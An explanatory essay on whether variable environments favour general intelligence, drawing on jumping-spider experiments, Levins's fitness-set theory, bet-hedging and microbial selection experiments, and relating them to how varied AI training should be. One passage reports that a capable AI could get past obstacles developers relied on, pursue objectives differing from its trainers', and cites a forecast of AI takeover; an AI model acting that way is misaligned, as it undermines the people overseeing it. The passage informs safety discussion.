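# Environmental variability, the evolution of general intelligence, and how varied AI training must be

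## What is being compared, and why does it matter for AI?

General intelligence is problem-solving ability that applies across different domains, as opposed to a set of separate skills. Some biologists think that changeable environments helped produce it. Richard Potts proposed in his variability selection hypothesis that unstable environments selected for adaptability in human ancestors. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because flexible behaviour improves survival under changing conditions. Developers of artificial intelligence apply a similar idea when they train a system on many different tasks, hoping that it will learn a general way of reaching outcomes instead of a separate trick for each task.

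Both lines of thought assume that success across varied conditions requires something general. That assumption could be false, because a large enough collection of fixed responses might do just as well. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's "law of requisite variety" is that a control mechanism needs at least as many possible states as the system it has to keep stable. *Extended spider cognition* (Japyassú and Laland, 2017) applies this law to animals. An animal in a more varied world therefore needs more varied behaviour. But the law concerns only the number of responses, so an animal could satisfy it either by storing every response or by working each one out when needed.

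### Natural selection and training

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Those variants become more common, and new differences arise among their descendants. Over many generations, small improvements add up to eyes, wings and hunting tactics, without foresight at any step.

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start at random values. To train it, engineers feed in examples and compute a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. They then calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and move the weights slightly in the opposite direction. In this method, called gradient descent, each update replaces the weights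 w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η sets the step size. In the common "stochastic" form, each step uses only a random selection of the training data.

Reinforcement learning is used when nobody can supply the desired output. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to collect more total reward over time. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same mathematics to describe animals, which also adapt their behaviour by trial and error.

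Natural selection and both kinds of training act on the inner workings of an animal or a network only through their results. Suppose two spiders catch the same prey using the same amount of energy, but one has a stored tactic for every victim while the other works out its tactics on the spot. They will leave the same number of young. Likewise, two networks with identical outputs on the training data have identical losses, even if one of them has merely memorised the answers. The difference shows only when they encounter something new. So selection or training will favour the general method only if it already has an advantage under current conditions, for instance because it needs fewer resources than an ever longer list of stored answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a similar reason why a model that must produce good outputs for a wide variety of inputs can gain by searching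 for a good answer instead of memorising one for each situation, though this leaves open how much variety is needed.

### What selection can produce

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, make a good test case, partly because their brains would fit on a pinhead. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reviews the experiments on them.

A specialist does well in one kind of condition and poorly in others. *Portia*'s relative *Evarcha culicivora* specialises in mosquitoes and has elaborate inborn mechanisms for hunting them. Particular odours sharpen its visual attention to prey, and particular sights sharpen its attention to smell. A fixed generalist does tolerably in many conditions without changing its behaviour. An imaginary *Portia* that crept up on every victim in the same way, and caught enough of each kind to live, would be a fixed generalist.

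Real *Portia* are more versatile. Some of that versatility is plasticity, or switching between inherited responses according to a cue from the environment. In one part of the Philippines, *Portia* prey on spitting spiders, which themselves hunt jumping spiders. *Portia* attack from behind unless the spitting spider is carrying eggs, in which case they approach head-on. Laboratory-reared *Portia* attack from behind the first time they meet a spitting spider, so they cannot have learned the tactic from experience.

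Learning, by contrast, is changing behaviour within a lifetime based on experienced outcomes. When *Portia* steps onto another spider's web, it plucks the silk with any of its eight legs and two palps (short feelers near the mouth), sometimes imitating a trapped insect. If a signal gets a useful reaction from the resident spider, *Portia* repeats it; otherwise, it tries new ones. Japyassú and Laland report that jumping spiders can learn to provoke small web-builders into a full attack on an insect that is not there, and to coax larger, more dangerous ones to the edge of the web without provoking an attack.

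Biologists do not all classify behaviour this way. *Categorizing experience-based foraging plasticity in mites* treats learning as a delayed kind of plasticity that follows experience, alongside immediate changes for which the nervous system is already prepared. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, call behaviour "flexible" only if the animal can modify the rules governing it through experience. Whatever the labels, the distinction between learned changes and built-in responses is worth keeping, because an animal with half a dozen rigid responses can look much cleverer than it is.

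Trial and error also requires repeated attempts, and an animal that hunts other predators may not survive many of them. Flexible problem-solving goes further, because it means finding workable behaviour in a situation for which no inherited or stored response exists. In one experiment that Cross and colleagues describe, a *Portia* stood on top of a tower from which it could see two displays, one holding lures made from prey spiders and the other holding pieces of leaf. Water, which *Portia* avoids, surrounded the apparatus, so to reach the lures it had to climb down, walk away from them, and choose the correct one of two walkways. Once it had left the tower, the experimenters removed both displays, so it could no longer steer by sight of the lures. Of 266 spiders, 251 chose the walkway that had led to the lures.

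Each spider had a single trial and no earlier contact with the apparatus, and the lures were on a randomly chosen side, so the spider could not have inherited or remembered the route. The reviewers think the spiders inherited a capacity for finding routes. They class *Portia* as "Popperian" in a scheme borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In this scheme, a "Darwinian" creature relies on solutions produced by natural selection, a "Skinnerian" creature finds its own by trial and error, and a "Popperian" creature works out a plan before acting.

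Still, detours are part of *Portia*'s ordinary hunting, so planning them well might be just one more separate skill. Results from a stranger puzzle help test this. Experimenters put spiders on an island in a tray of water, surrounded by a ring-shaped atoll. A spider could leave by leaping or swimming. The experimenters chose at random which method would work, and used a small scoop to make waves that carried the spider across or pushed it back. *Portia* usually repeated a method that had succeeded and switched after a failure. In a comparison of nine species, the seven that use trial and error to find web signals that lure prey solved the puzzle, while the two that don't use such signals gave no sign of solving it. There was a similar difference within one species of *Portia*. Spiders from Los Baños, a Philippine rainforest with a wide range of prey spiders, solved the puzzle by trial and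 error more often than spiders from Sagada, a mountain pine forest with fewer kinds of prey.

This suggests that a way of learning that evolved for hunting may have spilled over into a problem unrelated to hunting. But two populations from such different forests differ in much besides their prey, and the island offers only two options, so the rule "repeat what worked, otherwise switch" is enough to solve it. Mikhalevich and colleagues argue that simple and sophisticated mechanisms can produce the same flexible behaviour, and that simple rules are sometimes both faster and more accurate than elaborate ones. They also argue against always preferring the simple explanation, because one behaviour in one experiment may belong to a wide repertoire that no simple rule could generate. If they are right, success on one problem is weak evidence of the mechanism behind it, and the useful evidence comes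 from testing the same individuals on many different problems. Cross and colleagues cite a study of this kind, in which 56 mice were given five learning tasks. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation. Cross and colleagues list this kind of test as future work for jumping spiders.

### How evolution maps onto training

The usual comparison treats both evolution and AI training as nested learning processes. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes three layers in nature. Evolution, the slowest, builds in knowledge that stays true across generations, such as an intuitive grasp of physics. Within a lifetime, an individual learns the general structure of its tasks, such as how to get around a city. Within a single task, it adapts quickly, such as when looking for a particular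 restaurant in a city it has never visited. Each slower layer speeds up learning in the faster one beneath it. For example, many animals are born with the ability to form place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular spot, but have to learn the layout of each place.

AI researchers usually work with an outer loop that shapes a learner and an inner loop in which the learner adapts.

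| Evolution | Training |
|---|---|
| Generations | Updates to the weights |
| A lifetime | An episode (one run at a task) or a context (the input a model works from) |
| States of the environment | Tasks |
| Inherited behaviour that ignores experience | Hard-coded heuristic |
| Learning | Adaptation within the episode or context |

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes a method that fits the table closely. A network starts from a set of seed weights, takes several steps of gradient descent on one task, and receives a score. The method then discards the adjusted weights and tells the outer loop only how the final score would have changed if the seed weights had been slightly different. Similarly, a spider passes on to its young the genes that made it a quick learner, but not the signals it learned. Large language models can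 also adapt without any inner-loop change of weights, through in-context learning, in which a trained network adjusts to a new task using only the information in its input.

Researchers disagree about whether training a network corresponds to natural selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) accepts stochastic gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection, though the gradient biases its variation. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) stresses that gradient descent cannot renew variation once it has used up the supply in the random starting weights. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) instead compares natural selection to selection among whole models or agents. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) points out that brains start learning with structure that natural selection has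 already given them, while networks often start from nothing. On that basis, one could equally compare training to a childhood.

### The comparison in AI research

*Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) is the fullest attempt to use human origins as a guide for AI. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier start from a view they saw gaining ground in reinforcement learning, that "intelligence is only as general as its environment requires". If so, the choice of environments matters as much as the choice of algorithm. Nobody can try every possible environment, and human evolution is the only process known to have produced an open-ended range of skills. They therefore propose borrowing from human behavioural ecology, the study of how environmental conditions shaped human behaviour.

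In their framework, a variable climate makes food supplies and predators unpredictable, and how animals adapt depends on the pattern of change. A constant environment may favour innate behaviour, while a varying one may favour plasticity. Learning is useful when conditions change noticeably from one generation to the next but slowly enough within a generation. Presumably this is because inherited behaviour would suffice without the effort of learning if nothing changed between generations, and what an animal learned one day would be useless the next if everything changed daily. For AI, they advise treating the rate of change as a setting to tune, so that tasks differ enough across the outer loop to make adaptability worthwhile but share enough for built-in behaviour to be useful.

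Nisioti and Moulin-Frier proposed a research programme but ran no experiments. A later simulation, *Plasticity and evolvability under environmental variability* (2022), explored part of it and found that high variability and abrupt transitions favoured adaptability. It also found that poor environments favoured plastic individuals, while rich ones favoured non-plastic individuals. However, it measured simple properties of genomes and behaviour rather than problem-solving.

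*Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021) takes the ecological idea further. In this interview with the computer scientist Manfred Eppe, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who heads the Flowers team, rejects any single scale of intelligence. Ants solve survival problems in extreme climates and chemical surroundings that people are very bad at solving, and many monkeys can remember the positions of ten numbers flashed on a screen, which people cannot. He concludes that human intelligence "is not general at all". It fits its own niche, in which culture keeps changing tools, concepts and social rules, so children must constantly learn new games.

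The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Human failures at the problems ants face show that human ability has limits, but ability can transfer to many different domains without transferring to all of them. A species whose niche consists of ever-changing rules has also adapted to novelty itself, which is close to what most people mean by generality. Eppe and Oudeyer do shift the question of the source of variety. For Oudeyer, that source is chiefly other people and their inventions, not the weather.

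Developers now vary training on purpose. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) separates three ways of doing so: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and adding environments with different rules. It argues that only the last will prevent agents from failing when an interface or the effect of an action changes. For *Portia*, the equivalents would be more hunts, more kinds of prey, and webs made of something other than silk. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the field as already broadening tasks and environments, and adds variation in the harness, the software through which a model acts.

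Whether this variety yields general ability or just more habits matters for safety, because the two kinds of system fail differently. An animal that relies on habit stops when the only route it knows is blocked, whereas *Portia* finds a way round. An AI system that can steer towards outcomes in new settings could likewise get past obstacles that its developers had relied on, whether or not it has a mind. It might also steer towards the wrong outcome. *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that a model which does its own searching needs to share its trainers' objective only on the training data, and compares it with humans, whom evolution shaped for leaving offspring but who pursue pleasure, love and curiosity. Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a supplement to an essay on AI takeover, forecasts that if developers simply train ever more powerful reinforcement-learning agents on diverse tasks, a takeover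 will eventually come unless they change strategy, even if they test for unintended behaviour and train it away. This forecast assumes that diverse training produces agents that can steer, rather than agents that only have more habits.

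## When does a varied environment favour generalists over specialists?

A varied environment can still favour specialists. A spider that is very good at catching one kind of prey and poor at catching another may leave more offspring than a spider that is mediocre at both. In the 1960s the population biologist Richard Levins worked out when selection should favour the specialist and when it should favour the fixed generalist. His answer depends less on how much conditions vary than on whether they vary within a lifetime or between generations. The theory leaves out learning and other flexible behaviour, so it shows how much breadth variability can produce without them.

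### Levins's fitness sets

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, considers an environment with two states, A and B. He describes each type of organism by its fitness in A and its fitness in B. Fitness here can mean the number of surviving offspring an individual leaves. On a graph with these two numbers as axes, each type is a point, and all the types a species could produce form its "fitness set". Along the outer edge of the set, a type can improve in A only by getting worse in B. Without this trade-off, organisms would evolve to be good at everything, as Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz (2004) point out in *Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes*.

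The shape of the edge matters a great deal. Levins assumes that each type has one condition that suits it best and does worse the further conditions are from that optimum. Suppose A is 20°C and B is 22°C. A type that does best at 21°C will be nearly as good as either specialist in both states, so the edge of the set bulges outward and the set is convex. If A is 10°C and B is 35°C, a type that does best halfway between may be bad at both, and the edge sags inward, making the set concave. (Rueffler and colleagues apply the words to the curve instead of the set, so their "concave" trade-off is the one that gives a convex set.)

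Levins found that a single intermediate type does best on a convex fitness set. On a concave set, selection favours the specialist in the more common state if every individual experiences both states. If the whole population lives in one state in some generations and in the other state in the rest, the best population is a mixture of types.

### Adding within a life, multiplying across generations

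Levins called this difference grain. Conditions are fine-grained if an individual experiences many environmental states in its life, and coarse-grained if it experiences only one. Prey is fine-grained for a *Portia* that hunts several kinds of spider, while the seasons are coarse-grained for an insect that lives six weeks.

Under fine grain, good and bad spells add up. If an animal lays eggs at a rate that depends on the current state, and spends a share p of its life in A, its lifetime total follows the arithmetic mean, pW<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p)W<sub>B</sub>, where W<sub>A</sub> and W<sub>B</sub> are its fitness in the two states. A rich spell makes up for a poor one. (Survival is different, because an animal that dies during a spell of B lays nothing in the next spell of A.)

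Success multiplies across generations because the survivors of one generation are the parents of the next. If a share p of generations falls in A and the rest in B, long-run growth per generation is the geometric mean, W<sub>A</sub><sup>p</sup> × W<sub>B</sub><sup>1−p</sup>, so one very bad generation can cancel the gains of many good ones.

Suppose that a specialist has a fitness of 2.0 in state A and 0.5 in state B, that a generalist has 1.2 in both, and that the states are equally common. Under fine grain, the specialist does better, averaging 1.25 against the generalist's 1.2. If whole generations alternate between the states, the generalist does better. A hundred specialists become 200 after a generation in A and 100 again after a generation in B, a geometric mean of √(2.0 × 0.5) = 1.0. A hundred generalists become 120 and then 144, a geometric mean of 1.2. After twenty generations there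 are still 100 specialists, but more than 3,800 generalists.

The specialist usually loses despite its higher average growth, because a few very lucky sequences of generations supply most of that average. Suppose a coin toss decides the state of each generation. Averaged over every possible sequence of 20 tosses, the specialist multiplies about 87-fold and the generalist 38-fold. But the specialist finishes ahead only if at least 13 of the 20 generations fall in A, which happens in about 13% of sequences, and its chance of finishing ahead is even smaller over longer periods.

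The specialist can also win if A is common enough. The table shows its mean fitness for different shares of A; the generalist's is always 1.2.

| Share of A | Specialist, fine grain (arithmetic mean) | Specialist, coarse grain (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| 70% | 1.55 | 1.32 |

Under fine grain, the specialist does better than the generalist once A is present more than about 47% of the time, while under coarse grain A must be present in more than about 63% of generations. When A's share falls between those figures, grain alone determines which organism does better.

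Coarse grain helps the generalist only if the members of a lineage face the same state at the same time. Suppose each individual lives in a single state, but half of a specialist's young always land in A and half in B. The lineage then grows by a factor of 1.25 every generation, and the specialist wins again. *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* therefore stresses the correlation in fitness between individuals of the same genotype. A drought across a whole region makes a lineage's growth vary between generations, while a patchwork of wet and dry fields mostly doesn't. In the patchwork, as *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* notes, individual differences cancel out in a large population, and the arithmetic and geometric means are the same.

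### Bet-hedging

Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging when it has lower average success than its rival but wins because its success varies less across generations. The generalist in the example is a bet-hedger, with arithmetic mean fitness 0.05 lower than its rival's but geometric mean fitness 0.2 higher. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) calls this kind of strategy "conservative" bet-hedging.

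Selection can favour bet-hedging even when bad generations are rare. Suppose a type has a fitness of 2.0 in nineteen generations out of twenty and 0.01 in the twentieth. Its arithmetic mean fitness is 1.9, but its geometric mean is only about 1.53, so a type with a steady fitness of 1.6 would replace it in the long run. *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes* describes how recurring extremes spread such strategies, which are inferior in moderate conditions. Their advantage would not be visible in a study of ordinary years alone.

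Another way to hedge is to produce several kinds of offspring. Suppose the earlier example also includes a B specialist, with a fitness of 0.5 in A and 2.0 in B. A genotype whose offspring develop half into A specialists and half into B specialists has a fitness of 1.25 in every generation, whatever the state, which is higher than the generalist's 1.2. This is a simple case of Levins's result for concave sets. On his graph, the straight line between the two specialists passes through (1.25, 1.25), and the generalist, at (1.2, 1.2), lies just inside it. If the generalist had a fitness of 1.3 in both states, the set would bulge outward and the generalist would be fitter than the mixture.

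Something must restore the mixture in each generation. If the two specialists breed true, one generation in A leaves four A specialists for every B specialist. Each specialist lineage has a geometric mean of only 1.0, so the generalist outgrows them both. Levins recognised that populations might not reach the best mixture, and claimed only that they should differ from each other in the same direction as their optima do. In his genetic model, which has one gene in two versions, the rules of inheritance limit which mixtures are possible, and a state that occurs only rarely does not broaden the population.

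Levins checked his conclusions with another model, in which a population has a fixed total of fitness to divide among the states. Under fine grain, it does best to put everything into the most common state. If conditions change between generations, it does best to divide its fitness in proportion to how often each state occurs, so that a state filling three-quarters of generations gets three-quarters of the total. Even with this division, the population's achievable growth falls as the environment becomes more uncertain. Levins deliberately used several models with different simplifications and trusted only the results they had in common, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The shared result was that uncertainty broadens the range of conditions a species can use, while a diverse but dependable environment leads to specialisation.

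So the number of different conditions is a poor guide to whether generalists will evolve. A generalist that evolves this way also doesn't need any information about the current state of its environment. A fixed generalist does the same thing everywhere, and a genotype with mixed offspring can produce each type at random.

Each type's fitness is also fixed in Levins's graph, whatever other types are present. Rueffler and colleagues extended the method to cases where fitness depends on competitors. In these cases, a population can evolve towards an intermediate type and, once there, split into two, because types slightly to either side can now invade.

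### Why generalists are not everywhere

Because most environments vary, Levins's theory can explain why specialists persist only if being a generalist has some disadvantage. The usual candidate is a direct genetic trade-off, in which a mutation that helps in one environment does harm in another. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) reviews the search for such trade-offs, mainly in viruses. Researchers have found them in some systems but far from all. How well viruses do on one host is sometimes negatively correlated with how well they do on another, sometimes positively correlated, and sometimes uncorrelated.

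Some trade-offs may exist but be hard to detect. Plentiful food in the laboratory can hide a disadvantage that would matter in the wild, and an experiment that measures only growth will miss a disadvantage in another trait. Trade-offs can also take time to appear. A population new to the laboratory is probably well inside the edge of its fitness set, so it can improve in several conditions at once. Once it reaches the edge, it can improve in one condition only by getting worse in another. Visher and Boots cite an experiment in which generalists adapted to several resources as fast as specialists at first but lagged behind over longer periods.

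Generalists could also fall behind without any trade-off. While a population lives in A, selection cannot act on a mutation that does harm only in B. Harmful mutations can therefore build up in traits that the organism rarely uses, and helpful ones spread slowly. A specialist in B faces selection on those traits in every generation. A generalist might match the specialist when it first evolves and still become less fit in B afterwards. Its wider range of habitats may support a larger population, which supplies more new mutations, but a useful mutation takes longer to spread through a large population.

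A long-running experiment on bacteria offers some evidence for each explanation. After 20,000 generations on one food, the populations had lost much of their ability to use others. Most of the loss came early, and lines with high mutation rates had not lost more than the rest, which fits trade-offs better than decay through disuse. After 50,000 generations, other researchers tested the bacteria on more nutrients with a different method and found that the lines with high mutation rates had lost more. Decay through disuse may therefore occur, but too slowly to show up before most experiments end.

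Recent theory identifies a disadvantage for generalists that the geometric mean does not capture. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* (McEnany and Good, 2026) models large populations without genetic exchange, such as microbes, in which many useful mutations compete at once. In its simulations, a specialist mutation can be about 10 to 100 times likelier to take over than a generalist mutation with the same geometric mean. A specialist mutation that arises at the start of a favourable period multiplies quickly, and with more copies, one of them tends to gain another useful mutation sooner. The resulting advantage grows and lasts beyond the favourable period. It is greatest when trade-offs are strong, and unpredictable switching increases it further. If this is right, the geometric mean predicts which of two unchanging types will win, but may not predict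 which of two lineages will win while both are still improving rapidly.

### Selection experiments

Researchers can use organisms with short generations to test directly when a varied environment favours generalists. They split one ancestral stock into populations, keep some in constant conditions and alternate others between conditions, and later compare all the populations in each condition.

In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) followed 448 genetically labelled lineages of brewer's yeast for 50 days, or about 500 generations. Some lived with a constant level of salt or copper, at 0%, 40% or 80% of the dose that would kill the ancestor. Others switched daily between two levels, such as 0% and 80%. Each level lasted about ten generations, so the grain was coarse.

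Fasanello and colleagues' analysis resembles Levins's graph. They plotted each lineage by its change in fitness without stress and at 80% stress, then drew a straight line between the average positions of the two groups of specialists. A lineage below the line had given up some fitness for its breadth. Of 105 lineages from the fluctuating salt treatments, 58 were clearly below the line, 30 were not measurably different from it, and 17 were clearly above. For copper, the figures were 46, 34 and 8 out of 88.

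So most generalists did worse than specialists, or at best matched them. Trade-offs probably don't fully explain this, because yeast that adapted to constant copper rarely did worse without it, yet the copper generalists still fell short. Fasanello and colleagues suspect that lineages adapt more slowly in changing conditions and that the generalists had not yet caught up.

The lineages above the line are harder to explain. Fasanello and colleagues report that some generalists outcompeted specialists in the specialists' own environments, though a lineage can be above the line without beating both specialists in this way. They suggest that changing conditions can help a population reach a combination of mutations that works well everywhere. Under constant conditions, that combination may be out of reach because the steps towards it are harmful, but a second environment may make those steps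 harmless. The experiment did not test this explanation.

In *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*, Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues (2021) tested whether the pattern of change matters. They switched 24 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which grows best at 37°C, between 15°C and 43°C. Eight populations switched in a fast regular cycle, eight in a slow one and eight at random. The researchers then grew a strain from a single bacterium from each population and called it a generalist if it grew significantly faster than its ancestor at both temperatures.

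Regular switching produced more generalists than random switching, but the evidence is weak. A difference that large would arise by chance about 5.4% of the time, just above the conventional limit of 5%. The speed of the cycle made no clear difference. In the regular treatments, the temperature changed only after the population had grown to a set density, so the bacteria had to grow at both temperatures. Under random switching, they only had to survive until the next change. The generalists may therefore have evolved because they had to grow at both temperatures, not because the changes were regular. The experiment also had no populations kept at a constant 15°C or 43°C, so it cannot show whether generalists grew less well at each temperature than specialists would have.

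The most encouraging result for generalists came from the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments*, Dutilleul, Réale and colleagues (2017) kept populations for 22 generations in uranium, salt, clean conditions, or salt and uranium in alternate generations. Each treatment had six populations of 500 worms, drawn from a mixture of 16 wild strains to give plenty of variation for selection. At first, the pollutants cut fertility by about 60%.

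At generation 18, the researchers moved worms from every treatment into both pollutants and waited three generations before measuring them, to separate inherited differences from the effects of the parents' surroundings. The alternated worms matched the salt specialists in salt and the uranium specialists in uranium. They also had more offspring in uranium than the salt specialists did, and more in salt than the uranium specialists did. Dutilleul and colleagues found no extra disadvantage from adapting to both pollutants.

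However, the uranium specialists were easy to match, because they did barely better in uranium than worms from the clean populations. They had more offspring early in life, but no more in total. The experiment also lasted only 18 generations. Fasanello and colleagues cite a review of 40 evolution experiments in which trade-offs were more often absent when conditions varied over time rather than in space, and when the populations had had less time to adapt. The nematode experiment was both brief and variable over time, so its lack of visible trade-offs is what one would expect from the review, and it may not last.

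Two experiments on the wheat curl mite, a crop pest, show how much the outcome depends on the conditions. In *Effective specialist or jack of all trades*, Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022) took mites that had lived on wheat and kept some on wheat, some on barley, and some on the two plants alternately, switching every three generations. The alternated mites evolved to use a wider range of hosts but did worse on each plant than the mites kept only on that plant, as the trade-off theory predicts.

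The specialists fit that theory less well. Mites kept on barley got better at living on barley and no worse on wheat. Mites kept on wheat got worse at living on barley without getting significantly better on wheat. Their loss looks more like the result of disuse than of a trade-off, although the original stock came from wheat and may have had little room to improve on it.

In *A sink host allows a specialist herbivore to persist in a seasonal source*, Laska, Magalhães and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of mite but paired wheat with smooth brome, a wild grass. They kept 10 populations on wheat, 33 on brome, and 30 that alternated between the two, again switching every three generations. Each population began with about 300 mites from a stock whose ancestors came from nine places in Poland.

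No generalist evolved. Every population on brome alone died out in fewer than 15 generations. Alternating brome with wheat only delayed extinction. The typical alternated population lasted 7.5 generations, compared with 4.5 on brome alone, and none lasted longer than 22. All populations on wheat alone survived the experiment's 39 generations. On brome, numbers held roughly steady for a few generations and then fell. Because the experimenters moved only about 300 mites at each change of plant, a population could not build up large numbers on wheat to carry it through the next spell on brome.

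Levins's theory predicts which of the existing types will do best. It does not guarantee that one of them is a good generalist, or that a population will survive long enough to produce one. The mites could adapt to barley but not to brome, even though both treatments changed hosts at the same rate. The same amount of variability can therefore make a species more general or drive it extinct.

Experiments that evolve one species alone may also make generalism look easier to evolve than it is in nature. In *Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity*, researchers evolved two bacteria-infecting viruses under changing temperatures, separately and together. Fluctuating temperatures selected for generalists when the viruses evolved alone, but competition limited their adaptation to the fluctuations when they evolved together.

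### Tolerance without flexibility

These experiments mostly produced wider tolerance. The successful yeast grew with and without salt, and the successful worms bred in both pollutants. Nothing suggests that they had become better at detecting a change or choosing how to respond, but the researchers mostly measured growth and fertility, which would reveal a new way of responding only indirectly.

Two of the *E. coli* strains from the slow cycle grew poorly at 15°C if they had already been living at 15°C, but at least as well as their ancestors if they had just come from 43°C. This suggests they had adapted to the order of the temperatures as well as to the temperatures themselves. Such an adaptation is still far from flexible behaviour, and it would presumably fail if the order changed.

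Yeast provides a clearer case of plasticity. When glucose is available, yeast keeps the genes for using other sugars, such as maltose, switched off. If the glucose runs out, growth pauses while the cells switch. New, Cerulus and colleagues (2014), in *Different Levels of Catabolite Repression Optimize Growth in Stable and Variable Environments*, found that the length of this pause differs widely among 18 strains. They then evolved a slow-switching strain in a changing environment. This often produced generalists with mutations in regulatory genes, which had much shorter pauses but grew more slowly when glucose was constant. The same treatment could also produce specialists that switched even more slowly and grew faster on glucose. According to their mathematical model, the pattern of environmental change determines which type has the advantage.

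Even the fast-switching yeast had only adjusted an existing control. They could switch sooner to a sugar their ancestors could already use, but they had not gained a way to handle a problem for which they had no stored response.

Animals that can move can also avoid the conditions that don't suit them. When Laska and colleagues put mites on pieces of wheat or brome leaf, 96.5% of those on wheat were still there after half an hour, compared with 77.6% of those on brome. In the field, the mites turned up on brome only when there was no wheat, and they seem to use it as a refuge between harvests. This choice can keep a specialist alive in a changing world, and it also weakens selection for coping with the worse condition, because fewer animals live in it. Behaviour that responds to the environment can therefore work against the evolution of a generalist body.

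Most of the worms and mites in these experiments spent nearly their whole lives in one environmental state, so an individual that could learn which state it was in and adjust might have benefited for the rest of its life. Whether selection would favour that ability over fixed tolerance depends on how reliably early experience indicates later conditions, which none of the experiments varied.

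## What kind of variability favours learning over fixed behaviour?

The behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991) that learning is an adaptation to a world that changes but stays regular long enough for experience to be useful. Biologists have often explained learning by change alone.

### Persistence between generations and within a lifetime

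Stephens's model separates two kinds of persistence. Persistence between generations is the chance that offspring live in the same conditions as their parents. Persistence within a lifetime is the chance that the conditions an animal meets on one occasion still hold on the next. In *On the Evolution of Learning*, Bergman and Feldman (1994) summarise Stephens's conclusion that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one.

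Persistence within a lifetime matters more than persistence between generations, because low persistence between generations can make an inherited habit unreliable but can't make experience more informative. Suppose one of two options is better at each choice, and w is the chance that the better option stays the same from one choice to the next. If w is 0.5, past choices don't help predict which option will be better next, so learning is useless however much conditions differ between generations.

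Changes within a lifetime also make inheritance less useful. The correlation between which option is better now and which is better n choices later is (2w − 1)<sup>n</sup>. If w is 0.9, the correlation is 0.8 after one choice but only about 0.11 after ten. If an animal makes ten choices in its life, conditions at its birth are a poor guide to conditions at the birth of its young, even if nothing else changes between the generations. Persistence within a lifetime therefore affects the inherited habit as well as the learner, while persistence between generations affects only the habit. In terms of grain, learning does best when each state of the environment lasts for much of a life.

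Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, found a similar pattern in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The programs evolved to follow nutrient trails using cues that indicated which way to go. Reflexes evolved where the trail patterns were stable across generations, while learning evolved where they varied across generations but stayed fairly consistent within a life. Even then, some things had to stay constant across generations, because learning evolved from simpler reflexes.

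### What learning costs

Suppose an animal makes T choices in its life, each between a right option that pays 1 and a wrong option that pays 0. A learner spends its first two choices exploring, with an average payoff of 0.5, and then chooses correctly 90% of the time. Its average payoff per choice is

(2 × 0.5 + (T − 2) × 0.9) / T = 0.9 − 0.8/T.

An animal with a fixed habit never explores, so its average payoff is p, the probability that its habit is right. The habit does better than learning if p exceeds 0.70 when T is 4, 0.82 when T is 10, and about 0.89 when T is 100. Exploring lowers the learner's total payoff by 0.8 however long it lives, so the average loss per choice is smaller in a longer life. But a long life doesn't remove the learner's remaining errors, so a habit that is right more than 90% of the time always does better.

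These figures assume that the right option stays the same for life. Suppose instead that, after the learner first uses what it learned, the right and wrong options have a 10% chance of swapping before each later choice.

| Choices in a life (T) | Learner's average payoff, no swaps | Learner's average payoff, 10% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.52 |

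With swaps, a learner that makes 100 choices does barely better than guessing, because it relies on the results of two early choices, which soon go out of date. If it instead started afresh every six choices, exploring for two and using the result for four, it would average about 0.70 over a long life. But it would have to keep using some of its choices to explore for as long as it lived.

A habit that is right in 95% of generations has higher average fitness than any learner in the example, but it can still lose to learning. If a whole lineage faces the same conditions at the same time, its long-run success depends on the geometric mean of its fitness across generations. The habit's geometric mean is zero because its fitness is zero in the other 5% of generations.

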